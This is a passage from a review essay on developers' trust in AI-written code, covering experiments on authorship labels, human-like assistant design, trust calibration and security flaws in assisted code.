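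If the shift is real, it could be a bad habit. A repair from a tool like GenProg has already passed the tests, so a reviewer gains little from reading those tests unless she looks for cases they don't cover.

Students rated fixes labeled as human-written as more readable and better styled, but rated those labeled as machine-written higher for overall quality. They were also more comfortable giving a critical task to the tool than to the programmer.

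### Snap decisions in a brain scanner

In the same year, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger experiment with much shorter reviews. The researchers recruited 37 students, who lay in a brain scanner and judged 60 small pull requests from GitHub. People had written all of the pull requests, but a third were shown with a picture of a man, a third with a picture of a woman and a third with a picture of a computer. Students saw the picture for five seconds and then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change.

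| Stated author | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers were less likely to accept machine-written changes. The acceptance rates for the three stated authors differ by more than chance would usually produce, but most of that difference is due to the high rate for women. The rates for the man and the machine are less than two percentage points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly 570 decisions each.

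The researchers used the brain scans to predict whether a reviewer was a man or a woman, based on how the reviewer's brain activity differed between code changes credited to women and to men. The analysis left out changes credited to a machine, so it doesn't show whether that label affected brain activity.

Afterwards, the researchers asked students how the machine's changes compared with the human ones. Students made 23 remarks that the supposedly machine-written changes were worse and 8 that they were better, although people had written all the changes. One student found them "more confusing and harder to read". The question prompted students to name a difference but didn't suggest which changes were better.

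### Naming a specialised tool

Experimenters can also label code with the kind of tool that wrote it. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) gave 72 master's students patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java programs. The patches came from six general repair tools and one security tool, SeqTrans, and all had passed the available tests. Students classified each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong. They also chose one patch to adopt for each vulnerability, even when every patch was wrong.

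The paper reports that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones. Its table of individual answers gives a higher figure for wrong patches, about 67%, but also shows that students called 56% of the correct patches wrong. Their success with the wrong patches therefore came mostly from a readiness to reject patches, and only partly from an ability to tell good ones from bad.

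Next, the researchers truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool, and falsely told the other group that a general tool was a security tool. Participants could then revise their choices, and both groups moved towards the tool labelled as a security tool, whether or not its patches were correct. SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. In the group given true information, participants switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times, and from one wrong patch to another 36 times.

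Papotti and colleagues attribute the switching to deference to authority. Students may also have taken the announcement and the later invitation to revise as a hint from their teachers. A vendor's description of its product could have a similar effect on developers in a company, but the vendor wouldn't have a teacher's authority over them.

The label only partly explains SeqTrans's popularity. Students adopted its patches more often than any other tool's (185 of 511 choices) even before they knew which tool had made them. Its patches evidently looked like good security fixes, and students with little security experience had few ways to tell that most were not.

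### Why the early results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments with human and machine labels are sorted by who really wrote the code:

| | Readers believed a person wrote it | Readers believed a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Alarcon and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Bertram and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
| A repair tool wrote it | Ryan and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues | Ryan and colleagues, Alarcon and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues |

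Alarcon's experiment is the only one that did not swap the author labels, and the only one that found a large preference for people in decisions about the code. The simplest explanation is that GenProg's repairs were harder to follow than human ones and readers rated them lower for that reason. Readers in Ryan's experiment disliked the same kind of code and blamed Bill for it more than they would have blamed a tool.

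The results also depend on what researchers asked, because labels changed opinions of identical code more than decisions about it. Ryan's students gave very different ratings under the two labels, but their willingness to use the repairs didn't clearly differ. Bertram's students thought the fixes labelled as human had better style but accepted slightly fewer of them. Huang's participants criticised the code labelled as machine-written but accepted almost as much of it as of the code labelled as written by men. A label can easily sway an opinion about style, while a decision to accept code also depends on whether it seems to work. However, decisions are cruder measures, and small experiments can easily miss modest effects on them.

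Ryan's experiments are weak evidence that experts are less accepting of machine-made patches, although Bertram and Huang both cite them for this. Ryan's professionals rated the repairs about the same under both labels, and their trust fell in Bill rather than in GenProg. With 12 people per label in each group, the experiments were also too small to establish that professionals and students differ.

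The human label isn't a neutral baseline either. Experiments have presented the human author as Bill, as an invented open-source programmer or with a photograph of a stranger, and people may trust each of these differently. In Huang's experiment, the gap between women and men as stated authors was almost three times the gap between men and machines.

### Code labelled as the work of a language model

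The machine labels in older experiments named research tools that few participants had used. Most developers now know language models from their own work, so an AI label may remind them of particular successes and failures.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to check and repair code from a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew did better, but they also searched the code more and had a higher mental workload. The heuristic-systematic model predicts this extra effort if the label makes people want more certainty. One participant instead expected that knowing the source would save effort, because only certain details of the logic would need attention. The comparison group had no label, so the experiment can't show whether an AI label works better than a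 human one.

Other experiments test how reviewers judge programmers who admit to using AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves (0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had). Thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, also found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

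Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty persists where nearly everyone uses AI. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers, almost 98% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally, each reviewed four pieces of code. The message with each piece ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or a statement that no AI was used. The researchers also varied whether the author was a junior (Level 1) or a principal engineer.

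| Effect on ratings, in standard deviations | Author's competence | Quality of the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI used, compared with not used | −0.03 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06) | No clear effect |
| Principal engineer, compared with junior | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The AI label had no detectable effect, but the job title changed ratings of both the author and the code, even though the code was identical. Here too, ratings changed more than actions did. The title had no clear effect on how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

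The result is strong evidence against a large penalty only if reviewers noticed the label. The label was one sentence in a short message, and Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether people had seen it. When reviewers of AI-labelled code left written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code. The difference shows that some reviewers noticed the label, but not how many. If the label affected only those who noticed it, and fewer than about 46% did, the data would still allow a penalty among them as large as Gai's, which would be about −0.28 on this scale. A finding that disclosure does no harm also suits Microsoft's commercial interests, although the same team reported an uncomfortable finding about job titles.

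In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues measured whether reviewers made the right decision, which neither Gai nor Butler did. They asked 385 people to review a change that included a proposed revision, and to accept or reject the revision. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was attributed to a person or an AI. The attribution had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with reviewers accepting incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

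The researchers expected people to rely more on shortcuts when code was complex, and this may well have happened, but complexity didn't clearly make the author label matter more. The shortcut may have been to accept whatever suggestion was on the screen, regardless of who made it. If so, hiding or displaying the author's name would do little to stop reviewers accepting bad code, and making changes easier to understand would do more.

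The older experiments showed no single pattern that the newer ones could confirm. The closest was that labels affect opinions more than decisions, and the results from Singh and Butler fit this. There is little sign that people are generally reluctant to accept code because a machine wrote it. Reviewers who don't use AI may still think less of a colleague who does, but there will be fewer such reviewers as adoption spreads.

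### What reviewers say about AI-authored pull requests

Surveys give a different impression. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% reported lower initial trust in the AI pull requests. If some uncertainty remained after review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

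These answers don't contradict the experiments. The practitioners were describing real pull requests, and if those from AI are more often wrong, lower trust in them is justified. Asking respondents to compare people and AI directly also encourages them to find a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a similar survey, reports that its questions about AI put somewhat more emphasis on human explanation, and that its results do not estimate the causal effect of authorship. Many of its respondents said they treated changes from people and AI the same.

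The survey answers may also reflect concern about unclear ownership, which the recent experiments left out. When Butler's reviewers read that an engineer had used AI, they still saw the name of the engineer responsible for the code. With a coding agent's pull request, it may be unclear who understands the change and will fix it later. In Rahman's survey, 29% said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-authored change, twice the share for a human-authored one. A reviewer could have this concern even if she thought the agent's code was as good as a colleague's.

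## Whether human-like interaction changes trust

Both a source label and the way a tool interacts with a developer can affect what she believes about the code's author. An assistant may have a name, write as "I", apologise for a mistake and explain its code in confident paragraphs. Designers add such features to make tools pleasant and easy to use, and critics worry that they lead people to trust the tools too much. Both groups tend to treat human-likeness as one thing, although its parts could affect trust quite differently.

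### Six kinds of human-likeness

The table suggests how each feature might affect the developer of the online shop's refund code. These are hypotheses rather than findings.

| Feature | Belief in the tool's competence | Belief in its goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | It seems to understand her shop, because its answers take account of her earlier questions | Asking and getting a reply feels like receiving help |
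| Name or persona | Little effect, unless the name suggests expertise | A familiar name may make it feel like an acquaintance |
| First-person speech | "I checked the refund rule" suggests that a check took place | "I want to get this right" suggests a motive |
| Warmth and politeness | Could go either way, since a chatty reply may look unprofessional | An apology suggests concern for her |
| Confident, fluent prose | A clear explanation suggests that the code is right | Little effect |
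| Description as a teammate | Suggests that it can do a colleague's work | Suggests that it shares the team's goals |

A developer's mistaken belief that a tool is competent is probably a greater danger to her code than a mistaken belief in its goodwill, because her view of its competence directly affects whether she checks the code it writes. Goodwill matters less obviously, although developers in interviews did care whether Copilot served their interests. A developer might also be slower to question a tool that seems considerate.

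All six features are part of human-like design, and people respond to them differently. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out that such design doesn't guarantee anthropomorphism but can still raise unrealistic expectations. People also anthropomorphise things that nobody designed to look human, such as car headlights. Researchers who change a tool's design therefore need to check whether users noticed anything human about it. Asking users how human a tool seems can't, on its own, show which feature was responsible.

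### A polite assistant called Socrates

In *The Programmer's Assistant*, Ross, Martinez and colleagues (2023) combined several of these features in one tool. It put a chat window beside a code editor and used Codex, the OpenAI model that also powered GitHub Copilot at the time. The researchers named the assistant Socrates and told it to be polite, eager, helpful and humble. They also told it to avoid sounding authoritative, so many answers began with phrases such as "I think". They hoped this would discourage people from accepting wrong answers uncritically.

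Before ChatGPT was released, 42 of the researchers' colleagues at IBM used Socrates, a polite and humble-sounding assistant, on small Python tasks. By the researchers' count, it answered 80% of requests correctly and completely and gave wrong answers to about 10%. Despite its humble tone, some participants accepted results that were clearly wrong or incomplete. The study did not compare Socrates with a blunt or nameless assistant, so it is unclear whether its politeness encouraged these mistakes or its hedging prevented others.

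The model's hedging came from the researchers' instructions and did not depend on how likely its answers were to be right. If "I think" appears before correct and incorrect answers alike, it can't help a developer decide which ones to check. At best it makes her a little warier of every answer, and she will probably stop noticing it after an hour.

When asked about Socrates's role, 81% of participants said it was "a great deal" like a tool, and only 14% said it was "a great deal" like a colleague. Yet 20 of the 42 wrote at least one social message, such as a greeting or thanks. One participant congratulated the research team and then added that Socrates had done a good job too. These 20 were more likely than the others to see the assistant as an adviser or reviewer, but just as likely to call it a tool.

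Thanking a program is weak evidence that a developer trusts its code, since many people say thank you out of habit. To find out whether politeness and trust are connected, researchers would have to compare how often polite and curt users accept wrong answers.

Conversation could also make trust more accurate, because a user can ask for reasons. One participant asked Socrates whether a test that Socrates had written was good, and then asked why. Socrates correctly listed three cases that the test covered, but didn't mention that the test had no zero or negative inputs. The participant thanked Socrates for its help. Most participants never asked for a justification.

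### Chat compared with autocomplete

Conversation is the only one of the six features that researchers have compared with an alternative in a programming experiment described here. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, had 24 programmers complete one Python task with Copilot's autocomplete, one with a GPT-3 chat window in the editor and one with only a web browser. Each task was meant to take 15 minutes. The averages for the two AI tools were:

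| | Autocomplete | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI snippets accepted | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Characters per accepted snippet | 43 | 205 |
| Total characters accepted from the AI | 514 | 818 |

The difference in total characters could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. They don't show which tool people trusted more, because autocomplete offers a line or two as a person types, while chat users typically ask for a whole function.

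Of the 24 participants, 12 met every test criterion with autocomplete and 13 did with chat, and their ratings of the two tools did not clearly differ. The experiment didn't measure trust, and it was too small to rule out a moderate difference in correctness. The tools also ran on different models, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the interface.

Participants in Ross and colleagues' study copied 66% of the code that Socrates generated, compared with a 27% acceptance rate that an earlier study reported for Copilot. The researchers attribute the difference to Socrates writing code only when asked, whereas Copilot makes unrequested suggestions. That seems a better explanation than Socrates's name or politeness.

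Chat might still affect how carefully people check code. When each acceptance brings in five times as much code, a developer who looks over each snippet once has more chances to miss a mistake. One of Weber's participants admitted putting less effort into understanding the code because the chat tool produced it so quickly. Others found the long answers distracting.

However, the clearest case of unchecked code in the experiment involved autocomplete. A participant with a lot of experience of AI tools copied in the task description, let Copilot write most of the program and finished in just under four minutes without testing it thoroughly, yet met an above-average number of requirements. So people can rely heavily on a tool that doesn't converse, and they sometimes do well with it.

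### Fluent prose as a sign of correctness

A confident explanation is the feature most likely to mislead a developer about whether code is right. *From Human-to-Human to Human-to-Bot Conversations in Software Engineering* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2024) draws on a study of 24 software engineers at ten organisations who used ChatGPT for a week in their normal work. Some expected it to be impeccable because it sounded so smart, and they lost trust when it made things up. Engineers with more modest expectations were often pleasantly surprised. By the end of the week, eight of the 24 had little or no trust in its answers.

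The engineers gave their opinions in a survey at the end, so some may have misremembered their earlier expectations. Those who lost trust may have been correcting an overestimate, so they didn't necessarily end up trusting ChatGPT too little. But the pattern makes sense if people judge a language model by a rule that works fairly well for human writers.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers on a programming forum are correct. Of the correct answers, 80% are well written, compared with 30% of the wrong ones, perhaps because people who understand a problem can explain it better. That makes 56 well-written correct answers and 9 well-written wrong ones, so a well-written answer has an 86% chance of being right. Now suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time but writes every answer well. Its well-written answers still have only a 70% chance of being right. A developer who judges the model by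 her experience of the forum will trust it too much, overestimating that chance by 16 percentage points.

Workers who spoke to Díaz and colleagues described the same problem. A content manager said a chatbot's errors are harder to detect because it "just answers like a person", and that a careless reader will simply use the answer. Policy analysts said the traditional advice for spotting fraud, such as looking for typing errors, no longer works. In both cases, language models have removed bad writing as a useful warning sign.

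Clear explanations are still useful because they help developers find mistakes. If the assistant writes that its function gives a full refund "before day 30", the developer can see that this contradicts the shop's policy, which includes day 30. A vague explanation would hide the mistake. But clarity misleads her if she takes it as evidence that the code is correct, instead of comparing the explanation with what the code should do.

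Expressions of confidence would be useful if they varied with the chance that an answer was right. Khojah and colleagues report that engineers wanted ChatGPT to indicate how confident it was, which it rarely did. Expressing the same modesty about every answer, as Socrates did, wouldn't have met that need any better than always sounding confident.

### Experiments with the general public

Experiments outside programming have tested human-like features more directly. Most of the participants were not programmers, and none of the tasks involved code.

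**Describing a product in human terms** seems to have little effect on whether people choose to trust it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of descriptions of invented AI products, such as two drones or two health apps. One description in each pair used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one described in human terms 51% of the time, which is not clearly different from half.

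The effect may depend on the product. For recommendation systems and personal assistants, about 56% of choices favoured the human-like description, while for other products the preference disappeared or differed between the paired products. People's knowledge of computers made no difference. But participants only read short advertisements, and some said they distrusted both products and chose the one they distrusted less. The study tested words such as "knows" and "tells" but did not describe any product as a teammate, so it provides little evidence about that feature.

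Making a chatbot behave more like a person has a clearer effect on how human it seems than on how much people trust it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted for a few minutes with one of four versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The versions differed in two groups of features. One was a human name and picture, informal language and an uneven response speed. The other was warmth, empathy, personal follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style.

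People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale when it had both groups of features than when it had neither, and they wrote more to it. But they didn't rate it as more competent or intelligent, and they didn't entrust more money to it in a game with real stakes. The result was precise enough to rule out all but a small average effect on the amount they entrusted.

A game of this kind mainly tests whether people expect the other player to treat them fairly, which is closer to goodwill than to competence, so the competence ratings are more relevant to code than the game is. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot and benefits from a finding that human-like design doesn't generally cause overtrust. The study is still good evidence about short, harmless conversations, because the sample was large and the ratings agreed with behaviour.

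The average may conceal differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like versions. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a name and informal language but no added warmth. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, because each version had only about 100 users per country. One tone may not suit everyone on an international team, but the results are too uncertain to justify a separate persona for each country.

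Changing each human-like feature separately shows that some matter more than others. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people consulted an AI financial adviser. The study varied the adviser's name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156"), picture (a man or a computer) and style (friendly or mechanical).

| Human-like feature | Increase in perceived human-likeness (seven-point scale) |
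|---|---|
| Friendly style, with small talk and pauses | 0.29 |
| Photograph of a person | 0.20 |
| Human name | 0.01 |

None of these features clearly changed trust in the adviser's competence or trust based on its warmth. But people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on warmth. Reani and colleagues conclude that the features increase trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human.

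The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers assigned the features at random, but they didn't assign how human the adviser seemed. Someone who liked its advice might have rated it highly on everything, including human-likeness. But the lack of a direct effect isn't strong evidence against a small one. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.39 were causal, trust in competence would rise by only 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). Even with 1,256 people, chance produces a gap that large about one time in five.

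The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019) describes an experiment in which people worked towards a shared goal with a partner that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but whether they took a partner's advice depended only on how good the advice was.

### Advice from a chatbot and from a person

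Human-likeness does not always increase reliance. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) found that people followed advice more when it appeared to come from a chatbot than from a person. They asked 48 people 20 questions about wilderness survival over a messaging service. The adviser was presented to half the participants as Hugo, a human researcher, and to the other half as a chatbot called COCCO, but an experimenter wrote or sent all the messages in both cases.

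After some answers, the assistant contradicted the participant, sometimes with a hint, and offered a chance to change the answer. These are the shares of contradicted answers that people changed:

| | "Chatbot" | Person |
|---|---|---|
| All contradictions | 64% | 31% |
| With a hint that the assistant volunteered | 73% | 47% |
| With no hint | 50% | 13% |

The assistant contradicted people whether or not they were right, so a contradiction without a hint gave them no good reason to change their minds. People still gave in to the chatbot half the time. The group that dealt with Hugo argued more, sending 75 messages to justify their answers, compared with 4 from the other group.

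COCCO and Hugo differed in more than name and stated identity. COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in twelve, and Hugo's wording was more varied. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers were testing the chatbot, and so followed its suggestions to see what would happen. With 24 people in each group, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than 33 points.

People who changed their answers did not necessarily trust the chatbot. Both groups found their assistant about equally helpful, and people who followed COCCO more often tended to think they had done worse. Some seem to have complied because it was easier than thinking of a reason to refuse. A developer who accepts an assistant's objection to her correct refund code, without asking what is wrong with the code, may be complying for the same reason.

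The experiment compares a supposed machine with a person and doesn't test whether a more human-like machine would have more or less influence. Human-like design might even reduce overreliance if it led people to argue with a chatbot as they argued with Hugo. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test the usual worry about human-likeness.

### What technology workers say about the hazards

In October and November 2023, Díaz and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States, including engineers, product managers and policy analysts. The workers didn't agree on what made AI human-like. Some mentioned the back-and-forth of conversation, some creative or funny output, and one thought ChatGPT's comma mistakes made it seem more human. An engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI, asking "how can you even define what it is to be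 human?"

Their main concern about trust was that fluent, natural language would lead people to overestimate a system's reliability and check it less. They worried particularly about children. Engineers said they were more cautious about these systems than other people because they had experience with the systems' errors. One still used Stack Overflow and its sister sites for 99% of error tracking, "Because I trust it."

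Such answers are better evidence of how the engineers saw themselves than of how other people behave. People easily believe that others are more gullible than they are, and the security study with Gemini CLI found that developers who say they distrust AI often accept its code without much checking. The focus groups also can't show how common these hazards are.

Workers raised two problems that trust experiments usually leave out. The first was extra work, since someone has to check convincing output and decide how a human-like system should behave, often without guidance from their employer. A policy analyst had left a previous job because AI-generated identity documents were overwhelming the company. The second was that human-like machines can make people doubt each other. A user researcher said that a participant in a remote study had asked whether she was an AI, and that she now had to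 prove she was human before people would open up to her. Something similar could happen in code review if colleagues begin to suspect that a machine wrote a careful explanation.

### What carries over to programming

There is very little direct evidence on programmers. None of the programming studies described here gave people identical answers in different tones or under different personas. Ross and colleagues tested one persona without a comparison, Weber and colleagues compared interfaces without measuring trust, and Khojah and colleagues relied on what engineers said after using one product. All three studied tools from 2023 or earlier, when wrong answers were more common and most participants were less used to talking to a machine.

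Programmers can often check an answer by running the code, which people answering survival questions can't do. The 2019 cooperation experiment suggests that people may follow good advice and ignore bad advice whatever the adviser looks like, at least when they can judge its quality. Participants in Ross's study accepted wrong answers, but they couldn't run anything, and one said that they simply had to trust that the code was correct. Programmers may accept fewer wrong answers in ordinary work.

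Running the refund code will reveal the day-30 mistake only if the developer tests that day, and an assistant's confident summary could lead her to think she doesn't need to. The tone would then affect which checks she makes. This seems a more likely danger than a friendly name leading her to keep code that visibly fails.

Technical knowledge may offer some protection too, but the evidence is mixed. In the financial experiment, the link between perceived human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance. In the experiment with product descriptions, computer knowledge had no effect. A programmer may know a lot about computers but little about the library or security rule the assistant is explaining, so her general expertise might not help much.

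A coding agent's prose may matter more than prose did in any of these experiments, because developers often start from the agent's final report. If the report is clear and confident, a developer may decide from it alone how much of the change to read. The evidence from short chats suggests that a name or a cheerful manner will have little effect on that decision. Fluent claims about what the agent has checked could have a larger effect, but these studies did not measure it.

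An inexpensive experiment could separate the effects of a message's confidence, its warmth and its use of "I". Researchers could prepare one set of correct and incorrect code changes and randomly vary each feature independently in the accompanying messages. Developers could run the code, and would estimate how likely each change was to be correct before accepting or rejecting it. If a confident tone made them accept more changes of both kinds, it would have made them less cautious without improving their judgement. If it also led them to run fewer tests, that would help explain why they accepted more changes.

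## Whether more trust leads to better or worse results

A developer who trusts a tool more may work faster, miss more defects, or not change what she does at all. Trust is expected to affect how much developers rely on a tool, reliance to affect their results, and results to affect their later trust. If so, more trust should help when the tool is reliable and do harm when it isn't. Gardella and colleagues tested all three links with novices and found evidence for only two.

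### A direct test with novices

The 27 participants were students in introductory programming courses. Seventeen took part in 2023 and ten in 2024, each group using the version of Copilot available at the time. Each student worked with Copilot for two 20-minute sessions on up to eight small Python tasks, and saw the next task only after solving the current one. They rated their trust in Copilot before and after each session.

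| Link | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of trust beforehand → suggestions accepted | −1% | −10% to +8% |
| One more suggestion accepted → tasks completed | +2% | +1% to +3% |
| One more task completed → trust afterwards (scale of 0 to 10) | +0.17 points | +0.07 to +0.26 |

The result in the first row leaves open whether trust has an effect. The interval is consistent with a student with three points more trust accepting anywhere from about 26% fewer suggestions to about 27% more. Gardella and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They point out that they observed only natural differences in trust, and that deliberately raising or lowering it might have revealed an effect.

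Students who accepted more suggestions tended to complete more tasks. The average was about 19 accepted suggestions per session, and a student who accepted 14 more than another would be expected to complete about a third more tasks. But this may be partly because completing more tasks led students to accept more suggestions. They had to solve each task to see the next, so those who worked quickly had more code to write and more suggestions to accept.

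Trust also fell by 0.46 points after a session for a student who completed no tasks, and was 0.17 points higher for each task completed. A student had to complete about three tasks to keep the same level of trust, and the median was two. So students adjusted their trust to the results they and Copilot achieved together. A student who did badly because she misread the instructions might therefore trust Copilot less.

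The ready-made tests and the undo command probably weakened the link between students' trust and their acceptance of suggestions, because students could quickly check a suggestion and reverse it. If writing a function takes five minutes and trying a suggestion takes 20 seconds, a student who expects 30% of suggestions to be right should accept them just as readily as one who expects 90%.

### When checking is worth the time

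Trust should matter more when checking takes real effort. Suppose an agent has changed the online shop's refund code and the developer has to decide whether to review the change. Four quantities matter:

- **p** is the chance that the code is right.
- **d** is the share of errors that her check would catch.
- **L** is the loss from each error she misses, in minutes of work.
- **k** is the cost of checking, also in minutes.

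If she doesn't check, her expected loss is (1 − p)L. If she does, she pays k and still misses some errors, so her expected cost is k + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Checking is the better choice when

(1 − p)dL > k.

With d = 0.7 and k = 5, the left side comes out as follows:

| Chance that the code is right | Loss per missed error | Expected saving from the check | Worth five minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 minutes | 8.4 minutes | Yes |
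| 95% | 60 minutes | 2.1 minutes | No |
| 95% | 600 minutes | 21 minutes | Yes |

The developer doesn't know p, so she relies on an estimate that depends on her trust in the agent. If a missed error would lose her 60 minutes, she should check when she thinks the code is less than 88% likely to be right. Misplaced trust wastes her time only if her estimate and the true figure fall on opposite sides of 88%. If the true figure is 80% and she believes it is 95%, she skips a worthwhile check and loses 3.4 minutes per change on average. If the true figure is 95% and she believes it is 80%, she checks unnecessarily and loses 2.9 minutes on average. But if the true figure is 80% and she believes it is 85%, she still checks, so her overtrust loses her no time.

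When an error wastes 600 minutes, a developer should be almost 99% confident in the tool's output before skipping the check. A developer who believes the tool is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, will still check. More trust can therefore help one developer, harm another and make no difference to a third, and a researcher who compares trust with results across all three may find no pattern.

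The formula leaves out factors such as the time she loses if she "corrects" code that was right and what she learns by reading the code. It also assumes that she bears the whole loss from an error. If she loses 60 minutes to an error but her employer loses 600, she may sensibly skip a check that the employer would want her to make.

### Security flaws that ordinary checks miss

In security work, a developer can check code carefully and still catch nothing, because insecure code often does what she asked for. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks with security risks. They randomly chose 33 to have an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the internet. The table gives the share of solutions that the researchers judged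 secure:

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. One person's result shifts the smaller group's percentage by seven points. After adjustment for experience and student status, the difference across all tasks was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task's difference met the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing several tasks.

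Perry and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the assistant to write secure code. On every task, people with secure solutions reported less trust than people with insecure ones. The gap was largest for the folder task, where trust averaged 1.5 in the secure group and 4.0 in the insecure group, and for the signing task, where the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. But of the 33 assisted participants, only four wrote a secure solution to the folder task and one to the signing task.

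Participants gave these ratings after finishing, so the comparison can't show that trust led to insecure code. Knowledge of security could explain both the lower trust and the better code. On the database task, people with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for people without it. But on the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often.

Assisted participants were also more confident, on average, that their solutions were secure. One of them received signing code that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing import, tested whether the code worked, and submitted it when the tests passed. This was a reasonable effort to check, but testing whether code signs a message catches hardly any security flaws, so d in the formula was close to zero.

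In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors often create vulnerabilities. Half had a Codex-based tool that suggested code as they typed. Students with the tool averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line, but slightly more per function that compiled (2.21, compared with 2.09 for the others). The two measures can give opposite results because longer code spreads the same number of bugs over more lines.

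According to the paper's summary, assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate "no greater than 10%" above the other group. The 10% is the most extra risk the researchers chose to tolerate, not a measured increase. They then tested whether they could rule out anything higher. For bugs per line, they could rule it out in functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to in functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

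Sandoval and colleagues recorded which suggestions students accepted but did not ask about trust. Students in the assisted group wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the bugs. Their own code was therefore about as faulty as the tool's, which suggests that rejecting every suggestion would have done little to reduce bugs. One student accepted ten suggestions containing the same memory error and had five instances of it in the finished program. Another student made the same error three times without ever receiving a suggestion that contained it.

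The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments, since Perry's one task in C showed no clear harm either. Both experiments used models from 2022, whose error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but security flaws were still hard to notice in the 2026 sessions with Gemini CLI.

### Correct and misleading repairs

In the security experiments, participants chose what to ask the assistant. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, instead controlled whether the suggestion was correct. They asked 40 students with a median of six years' programming experience to fix real bugs in Java projects, allowing about 30 minutes per bug. Each student worked on one bug without a suggestion, one with a misleading repair from a tool, one with a correct repair from a tool and one with a correct repair from the project's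 developers. Every suggested repair, including the misleading ones, passed all of the project's tests.

| Suggestion | Correct repair submitted | Wrong repair that passed the tests | Repair that failed a test | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Misleading, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from a developer | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

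The last two rows add up to more than 40 because the tool's repair and the developers' repair were identical for one bug, and the researchers counted those sessions in both rows.

According to the paper, a correct suggestion from a tool raises the odds of debugging success by 14,000%, after adjustment for the person and the bug. The share of students who succeeded rose from 38% to 98%, about 2.6 times as high. Misleading suggestions lowered the odds of success by 65%, and the success rate fell from 38% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of wrong repairs that passed the tests rose from 6 to 27, which is much too large an increase to be due to chance.

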